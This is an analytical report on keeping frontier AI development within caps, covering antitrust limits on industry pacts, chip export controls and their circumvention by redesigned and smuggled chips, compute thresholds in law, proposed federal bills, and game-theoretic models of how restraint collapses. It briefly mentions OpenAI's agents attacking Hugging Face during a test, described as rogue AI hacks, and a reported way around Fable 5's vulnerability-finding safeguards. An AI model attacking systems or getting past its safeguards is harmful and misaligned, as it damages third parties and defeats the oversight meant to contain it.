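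If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court instead applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. So companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own schedule are much safer legally than companies that promise one another to go slower. But the safer arrangement leaves out the promise that would relieve the pressure. A federal statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

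Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that governments could mediate or waive antitrust rules. Without that help, even companies that trusted one another might be afraid to put a limit in writing. The consumers' lawsuit against Anthropic and its rivals shows that the legal risk is real. An informal understanding would be harder to attack in court but much easier to abandon.

It would also be hard to penalize cheating under a private agreement. The members could promise to pay damages for breaking it, but a court that considered the agreement illegal would be unlikely to make them pay. The remaining threat would be that the other members resume development too, which would end the limit for everyone.

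Anthropic's remaining commitments are partly public promises to slow down if every rival does the same. Such promises let each company set its own policy. But before slowing down, Anthropic must obtain strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. A government could require that information from every company, and could itself punish a company that broke the limit, so its competitors would not have to.

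## How governments' own compute and capability limits have fared

No government is known to have capped training compute outright. The closest cases are US controls on selling AI chips to China, several laws with requirements that apply above a set threshold, and a June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take two finished models off the market.

The chip controls have been tested the longest. They set numerical limits, and both sellers and buyers have had strong reasons to get around them since 2022. But they restrict the hardware a country can buy, so they still let a Chinese company train as large a model as its chips can handle.

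### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any AI chip that reached both of two limits. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. A designer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's connection to other chips, without reducing its arithmetic speed.

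Nvidia did this with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. The A800's connection ran at 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the two chips did arithmetic roughly as fast as the A100 and H100 they replaced. This was circumvention, since Nvidia complied with the rule's wording and China still got fast training chips. DeepSeek trained V3, a near-frontier model, on about 2,000 H800s.

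Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of any chip redesigned to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In practice the department took a year. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected this to capture the A800 and H800. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), interpreted the change as a message to chip companies not to design special versions for China, because the rules would catch up with them.

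Nvidia still designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new controls. It scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the controls began. The H20 reads its memory faster than an H100, which makes it better suited to running models. But it has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so a developer needs nearly seven H20s to do the same training. The second limit therefore worked better than the first.

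Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. The department issued a rule to address this on 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling violates the controls directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, so the total would reach the lower end of the range even if almost no smuggling went undetected.

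Other evidence is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though none of it is precise. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records and finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the 2025 price used earlier, the difference would buy about 100,000 H100s.

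Prosecutors have reached only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. At the price per chip in the Texas case, the median estimate would be worth over a hundred times the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million in fiscal 2024 for its work on all kinds of exports.

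Enforcement can also be slow even when investigators have a suspect. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, report that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. A delay that long would be too slow for a treaty with a response window of a few months.

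These numbers are a reason for caution about any plan that depends on knowing where chips are. Even the low estimate is almost three times the 100,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to hide at one site. However, smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites and owners, and the United States didn't track chips after their sale the way Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require. The Chinese government also had no duty to help enforce American controls. Under a treaty, it would have to help with enforcement, though it would also be one of the parties most able to cheat.

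The controls still seem to have had some effect. Even if smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, with the rest coming from legal purchases and domestic production, the total remained far below that of the United States. But the United States also had more money to spend on chips and a larger cloud industry, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to the controls.

### Permission to sell again

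The United States has also loosened the controls itself. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

A much larger withdrawal followed in December, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This chip has more memory than the H100 and matches it in arithmetic, which puts its score at over three times the 2022 limit. Trump announced the decision the same day the Justice Department announced its smuggling case, which also involved H200s.

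Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If most of them were about as fast as an H100, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The approvals show how quickly a government can give up a limit, but they had not added to China's computing power by May because none of the chips had shipped. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

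Congress may make the next withdrawal harder. Lawmakers want to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding restrictions. If the ban became law, the department could no longer approve such sales under its own rules, and a president would need Congress to change the law to allow them.

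### Whether moving the limit prevents crowding

Nvidia's chips raise the question of whether any precise limit will lead companies to aim just below it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) studies this by simulating 80 firms. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn from experience which strategies work, and they copy successful rivals.

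A firm complies if its risk r is no higher than the legal limit θ. He measures crowding as the share of firms for which

0 ≤ θ − r ≤ 0.045

The limit starts at 0.58, so at first this band covers risks between 0.535 and 0.58. He calculates crowding from what firms actually do, and separately from the noisy signal that the regulator sees. Otherwise, a more accurate signal could be mistaken for a change in firms' behavior.

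He then compares five kinds of regulation. One has a vague rule that never changes. The other four have a rule precise enough for software to check, and three of these also let the regulator respond. An adaptive regulator changes the limit and the frequency of audits when it sees harm or crowding. A learning regulator learns by trial and error when to tighten or relax. The anti-gaming design makes audits partly random and adds a review when there are signs of harm, even if the firm has kept within the limit. It stays within its normal audit budget.

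| Regulation | Share of firms just under the limit | Violation rate | Harm to consumers (index) | Rule changes (index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rule | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise, fixed rule | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise, adaptive rule | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Precise, with a learning regulator | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 | 3.11 |
| Precise, with the anti-gaming design | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 | 0.20 |

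The figures are averages over the last 30 percent of each run, with 30 runs for each kind of regulation. Adaptive rules reduce harm and violations, but their effect on crowding is too small to distinguish from zero. Many firms move to the new limit. The learning regulator does better, but it has to change the rule constantly.

Random audits help only a little. In a smaller set of runs, removing the randomness from the anti-gaming design raises crowding from 38.3 to 38.9 percent and hardly changes harm. Removing the review for signs of harm raises crowding to 39.7 percent and harm from 0.177 to 0.197. Increasing audits by a third, with neither feature, leaves crowding at 40.8 percent. Reviewing firms' behavior for signs of harm therefore achieves more than checking more often whether they have exceeded the limit.

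Even the anti-gaming design leaves slightly more crowding and harm than the vague rule. This result is a poor argument for a vague compute cap, since a developer could dispute every alleged breach, but it suggests that inspectors should test some models trained just below a cap and be able to act on what they find. But the signs of danger in such tests can be hard to read, as METR's work on Sol showed, and He's design works best when harm is easy to observe.

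He made up the firms' costs and profits, so the percentages don't predict how real companies would behave. The simulation also leaves out courts and lobbying, and it has 80 similar firms, while chip export controls involve a few very large sellers. But the history of the controls fits the result for adaptive rules quite well. The 2023 change reduced what China could buy legally, and Nvidia responded with another chip just under the limit.

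### Trigger thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

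The withdrawal came when the rule would have placed little burden on companies. Nine months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, still cited estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A newly elected government can therefore remove a limit before the pressure to break it has built up. An executive order is especially easy to withdraw because the next president can do it with a signature.

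The European Union's threshold is set by statute. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP, though it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power brings the law closer to a capability cap, because the Commission could use it to stop the sale of a dangerous model, though not to stop a company from training one.

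Neither number is useful unless developers count in the same way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out seven rules meant to make the count harder to game and consistent between companies, without discouraging work that reduces risk. If safety training counted, for example, a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to do less of it.

American states have so far set only thresholds that trigger obligations. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California came closer to a capability cap in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed SB 53, which is narrower.

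SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment notes that the law's compute threshold also missed DeepSeek's models, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, California officials must report each year on whether the threshold needs changing.

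In November 2026, a group of experts advising Newsom recommended going much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, the state would set safety standards, require independent tests during training, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. This would be a true capability cap, but the legislature has not yet adopted it.

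Other states may face federal opposition. A Utah bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would not have stopped anyone from training or releasing a model, so a cap would probably meet stronger opposition.

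### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, four months after its letter to Utah, the same administration used its export control powers, through the Commerce Department, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night because it had no other way to be sure of complying.

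The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's other models remained available.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, less than three weeks later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The White House had also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

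The order resembled a capability cap because it responded to a dangerous ability and doubts about a safeguard. But it set no threshold that other companies could apply to their own models, it concerned access by foreigners, and it did not limit training. The order's speed shows that a government can enforce a limit on release within hours if a single company runs the model on computers that the company controls.

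It is harder to say how such an order would fare over a longer period, because Anthropic obeyed at once and the restriction ended before customers had much time to move elsewhere. The government had published no test for lifting the restriction, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met a safety requirement or the government gave way. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued soon afterwards that the incident showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks.

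### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has not passed a limit on frontier AI, but members have written several bills that would let the government stop a model. The table lists the main ones.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | Operation of a system, after an incident |
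| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Frontier models; the original bill used 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Release of any model without a licence |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Frontier models and the companies that develop them | Release of unsafe models, and growth in capability or inputs beyond set bounds |
| Sanders and Casar bill | AI that exceeds human control | Superintelligent AI, permanently |

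The Kill Switch Act would measure training in dollars. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more, so the compute threshold would rise automatically.

Two members of Congress introduced this bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system offered to others. The attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

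The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the caps that researchers have proposed. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to frontier models, which could include compute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing, and note that it is the only one of the three newest bills with a Republican sponsor. They see delay as its biggest problem, because although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

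If training methods improve sixfold a year, a fixed compute limit would allow about 15 times as much capability, measured in equivalent compute, after such a delay. The bill avoids this by letting the agency set the limit later. But a later administration could use the same discretion to set a much looser limit.

Anthropic's proposal has drawn criticism from both directions. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to replace this trigger threshold with one based on capability as training gets cheaper. A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage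 or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the compute threshold is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and that smaller developers would struggle to afford compliance. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $14 million at the rent used above, so many start-ups could reach it. Few of them would have enough revenue or research spending to meet the bill's other test, though, so Sacks's objection is much weaker if the final bill keeps that test.

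A higher threshold could also miss the models it is meant to cover. If Anthropic is right that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^27 would exclude them, even though some advanced the frontier. There is therefore quite a strong case for using 10^25 in a rule that only selects companies for testing, but it would be a poor threshold for a ban, for the reasons Sacks gives.

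Other critics think Anthropic asked for too little. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company should not have started with such weak terms. He was answering Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who had said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into law.

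Amodei gave more detail on some of those ideas on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block training or use when capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not kept up. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try this for 14 days on its own, and it has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 and 60 days suggests how much longer a company might wait if its rivals had to do the same.

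Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar responded that slowing down is not enough and called for the ban he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes some federal law more likely. But Trump could veto it, and the law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the scope and timing of any legislation are uncertain under divided government. None of the three newest bills would override stricter state laws, so a weak federal law would not necessarily stop California from adopting the cap on self-improvement that its experts recommend.

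## Whether restraint weakens by degrees or collapses at a threshold

Companies or countries under a shared cap could abandon it one by one as pressure grows, or nearly all of them could comply until most break it together. A gradual failure gives enforcers some warning and time to respond, while a sudden one may follow a record of compliance that looks perfect.

### When breaking a cap pays

An actor has a reason to break a cap if

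gain from breaking it > chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose a forbidden model would earn a company $3 billion and the fine is $10 billion. A 20 percent chance of being fined would not deter the company, but a 40 percent chance would, because the expected penalty rises from $2 billion to $4 billion. Damage to reputation also counts as a penalty, and a government might face sanctions or sabotage instead of a fine.

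How a cap fails depends largely on how the chance of punishment changes as more actors break it. The following examples use invented numbers to illustrate this.

Imagine ten laboratories deciding whether to break the cap. The least tempted would gain 1 unit times the pressure, the next 2 units times the pressure, and so on up to 10. Each expects a penalty of 5 for a violation, such as a 50 percent chance of losing 10, however many others violate. At a pressure of 0.6, only the two most tempted laboratories would gain more than 5, so two violate. At a pressure of 1 five violate, and at 2 eight do. If the pressure then falls back to 1, three of the eight return to compliance. Doubling the expected penalty while the pressure stayed at 2 would also reduce the number of violators to five.

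Now imagine that all ten laboratories have the same gain. The penalty is 10, but the enforcer can punish only two violators in each period and picks them at random. A laboratory that breaks the cap alone will certainly lose 10. If there are n violators, and n is at least 2, then

expected penalty = 10 × 2 / n

If all ten laboratories violate the cap, the expected penalty for each is only 2. When the gain from violating the cap is between 2 and 10, universal compliance is stable, because a lone violator would lose more than it gained. Universal violation is also stable, because a laboratory that resumed complying would give up more than the expected penalty of 2 it avoided.

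If the gain from violating rises above 10, compliance collapses. Lowering the gain to 9, or even 5, may not restore compliance, because everyone is still violating and the expected penalty is still 2. Compliance is sure to return only when the gain falls below 2.

Rising pressure also makes compliance more fragile even before anyone breaks the cap. At a gain of 3, a laboratory does better to comply unless it expects at least six others to violate. At a gain of 8, that number falls to two. A rumor could then start a collapse, even if inspectors had recorded full compliance until then.

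The collapse is sudden partly because the laboratories are identical and all reach their limit at once. But restraint can still collapse suddenly among laboratories that differ if enforcement is scarce. The table uses the laboratories from the earlier example, whose gains are 1 to 10 units times the pressure, and compares a fixed expected penalty of 5 with an enforcer that can impose only two penalties of 10.

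| Pressure | Violators, fixed expected penalty | Violators, two punishments, pressure rising from a low level | Violators, two punishments, pressure falling from a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.05 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

With two punishments available, enforcement at first works better than the fixed penalty. At a pressure of about 1.11, breaking the cap becomes worthwhile for a second laboratory. A third violator would then face only a two-in-three chance of punishment, low enough to tempt it, and a fourth would face a one-in-two chance. Nine laboratories end up breaking the cap, and the pressure has to fall below about 0.67 before all of them comply again.

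Real enforcers often lack capacity. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted allows at most 20 challenge inspections of each country a year, and the American bureau that polices chip exports has a budget far smaller than the trade it is trying to stop. Chips that stop working without a new licence would avoid much of this problem, because they would stop working for every violator, however many there were.

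### Firms that hold each other back

Restraint can also last without an enforcer if each firm expects its rival to respond to a breach by racing. In the two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, which advances at a fixed speed g while the firms can go as fast as 1. Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each earns profit at the rate

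e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose that disaster arrives at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety can pace themselves at speed g or race at full speed. In years of current profit, these two futures are worth

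pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either can get at least the value of racing by racing forever, whatever its rival does. If λ is above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, the danger is great enough that a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

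With the figures used earlier (g = 0.5, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3), the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.20 a year. Between these cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last.

If the disaster rate varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant rate that would give racing the same value. Both cutoffs fall as the rate of safety progress, g, rises, which makes pacing easier to sustain. More patient firms are also more likely to pace if the danger grows as they get further ahead of safety.

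A sudden collapse is possible in the middle range. With a disaster rate of 0.10 and a discount rate of 20 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 5, so both firms prefer pacing. But a firm that expects the other to race would lose its lead by slowing down and gain only a short period of safety. The firms could therefore switch from pacing to racing because they stopped trusting each other, even if the technology and the danger had not changed.

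Restoring restraint may take a bigger change than ending it. The theorem does not determine which outcome firms will choose in the middle range, but suppose they keep doing what they are already doing as long as that remains an equilibrium. Firms that are pacing would continue until the disaster rate they perceived fell below 0.05 a year. Once they were racing, they would stop only if that rate rose above 0.20.

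A long enough race can rule out restraint altogether. With the same figures, the equations imply that two equally capable firms do better to keep racing once safety would need more than about 2.3 years to catch up with them, because waiting would mean years without growth while the danger continued. Firms that began level with safety would reach this point after about 2.3 years at full speed.

Whether restraint collapses after a single breach also depends on how firms respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat to race forever after any breach can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth more than racing. But under this threat, one breach, or one false report of a breach, would end all restraint. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach, the arrangement would have a 40 percent chance of ending by mistake within ten years.

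A gentler response can work over the same range of risk. When one firm gets slightly ahead, it waits for the other to catch up, and then both go back to pacing. This corrects small lapses, provided that the firms can see each other's progress.

### Hidden progress

Companies usually develop a model privately before revealing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that cheats can work at full speed for L years before its rival notices. By then the cheater has a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing at once.

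The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last, calculated from their formula with the same figures as before.

| Disaster rate (per year) | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 5 months |
| 0.08 | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 28 months |
| 0.15 | 71 months |
| 0.20 or more | any |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because a six-month lag is then enough to make cheating advantageous. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that American companies already hold back their best models for about two months. The tolerable lag could also change over time, since the response window shrinks as compute builds up during a pause.

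Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. This gives companies a selfish reason to accept such evaluators, which is more dependable than goodwill. But an evaluator who reports only to the company, or whose findings the company can block, would not help rivals learn of its progress sooner.

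The model treats safety progress as automatic and has only two firms, so its cutoffs are not estimates for the real industry. The only loss from a disaster in the model is the firms' own profits. Firms that also cared about other people's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Why a common pledge unravels

A promise to go slowly is much weaker if nobody responds when a laboratory breaks it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies three laboratories that each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three stand to gain. A laboratory that speeds up therefore gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

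Gan measures the benefit of delay by V, the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month removes. If the laboratories decided together, they would accept another month whenever V was at least r, the monthly discount rate. A laboratory that decides alone accepts it only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the right-hand side comes to 8.3 percent. That is 33 times what the laboratories would require if they decided together.

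| Share of compute for capability research | Hazard removed by one more month of delay (V) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.25% | 6% |
| 0.33% | 0.75% | 12% |
| 3.1% | 2.75% | 33% |
| 11% | 5.0% | 53% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 75% |

Suppose all three laboratories pledge to spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research, the shared level that is best for them jointly. At that level, another month of delay removes far less than 8.3 percent, so each laboratory gains by speeding up. The same is true at every shared level up to 50 percent. A pledge that starts to slip therefore keeps slipping until the laboratories are racing again. The model compares only the points where spending settles, so it does not show whether the slide would take days or years.

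This result depends on each laboratory choosing one research share and keeping it. No laboratory can threaten to speed up if another does, a threat that can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan acknowledges that letting laboratories respond to one another could change the outcome. The argument is strongest against a pledge that nobody can check or that can be broken without consequences.

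In this model, a laboratory that pauses alone lowers the risk of catastrophe but loses most of its chance of winning the prize. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the improvement that the same limit would bring if all three kept it, a little less than one laboratory's proportional share. But the laboratory that pauses would finish about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent.

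Small changes in the market can have large effects. With two laboratories, the race settles at 11 percent research instead of 50, and with four it reaches the maximum of 95 percent. Doubling κ also pushes three laboratories to 95 percent, while halving it brings them down to 8. A strong new competitor could therefore cause what looks like the sudden collapse of a norm, even though each laboratory was only adjusting to tougher competition.

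Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Even if all three laboratories in the model had to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, they would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

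Complete openness would also remove the incentive to race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work private, and either would restore part of the race.

These percentages are scenario values. Gan set κ to make the three laboratories spend half their compute on research, so the model does not independently explain why they race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a laboratory deciding alone would require 6.9 times as much benefit from a month's delay as the group would, instead of 33 times. The pledge would still unravel, but less would be lost as a result.

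### Whether greater danger brings restraint

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough risk of disaster stops the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not do so at the last step, when two countries are each deciding whether to be the first to deploy an extremely powerful AI. The payoffs are

deploying first = q(1 − S)V − (1 − q)D − I

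following = qSV − (1 − q)D

where V is the value of the AI, q is the chance that it is safe, S is the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second, D is each country's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of the investment. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both cases, so it drops out when a country compares them. The country prefers to deploy first whenever V is above

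I / ((1 − 2S)q)

and this threshold does not depend on D.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything, I is 1, q is 80 percent and D is 20. A country would rather deploy first than follow once the AI is worth 1.25, but deployment is worth the risk only if the AI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a country deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If D rises to 100, the region extends to 26.25. Its lower end stays at 1.25, so a greater danger makes deployment more harmful on average without making it less likely.

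A country that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to rush. If it thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by a tenth of D, the loss from a catastrophe. If D is 20, that reduction is worth 2, twice the cost of the investment, so the country would deploy even an AI with no economic value.

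Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one of the two countries will deploy. If one country waits and an equally careless rival deploys instead, waiting protects nobody. But if waiting might lead the rival to wait too, or give both sides time to make the AI safer, D matters again. For the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe, slowing down does reduce the danger, at least for a while. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely.

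How restraint fails may depend on whether countries have already begun racing. RAND (2025) modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. According to Tan, RAND found that safe development can become stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The game then becomes one of coordination, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. Tan attributes the difference between RAND's result and that of the later model to timing, because RAND's game covers the choice of whether to start racing, whereas in the later model the race is already under way. If both models are right, countries would find it easier to keep an agreement than to restore one after it had failed.

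*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to the more hopeful view, suggesting that dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation. This makes sense if countries have many chances to adjust their behavior, since restraint today then reduces the danger they face later. The argument is less reassuring about a final decision that nobody can reverse.

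Monitoring could keep restraint stable for years but make a late failure more sudden. Tan expects reliable inspections to reduce the pressure early in a race, because a country that knows its rival is years from success has time to be careful. As the rival gets close, the country learns from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and it may then deploy an unsafe system before its rival can finish.

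Tan's remedy is to combine monitoring with a promise to share the gains. The share that would remove the premature rush is

S = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

In the example with D at 20, the country that came second would have to receive about 44 percent of the value. It would be hard to get a credible promise of that share from a country that expected the winner to dominate the world. The alternative is to require a deposit of twice D, which a country would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system, but Tan concedes that this is more than anyone could pay in a true catastrophe.

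Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training, but two weeks is too short to test that prediction.

### A race game with people and language models

Formal models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) compared that assumption with how people and language models play a simple race. They ran the language models and took the human results from an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han.

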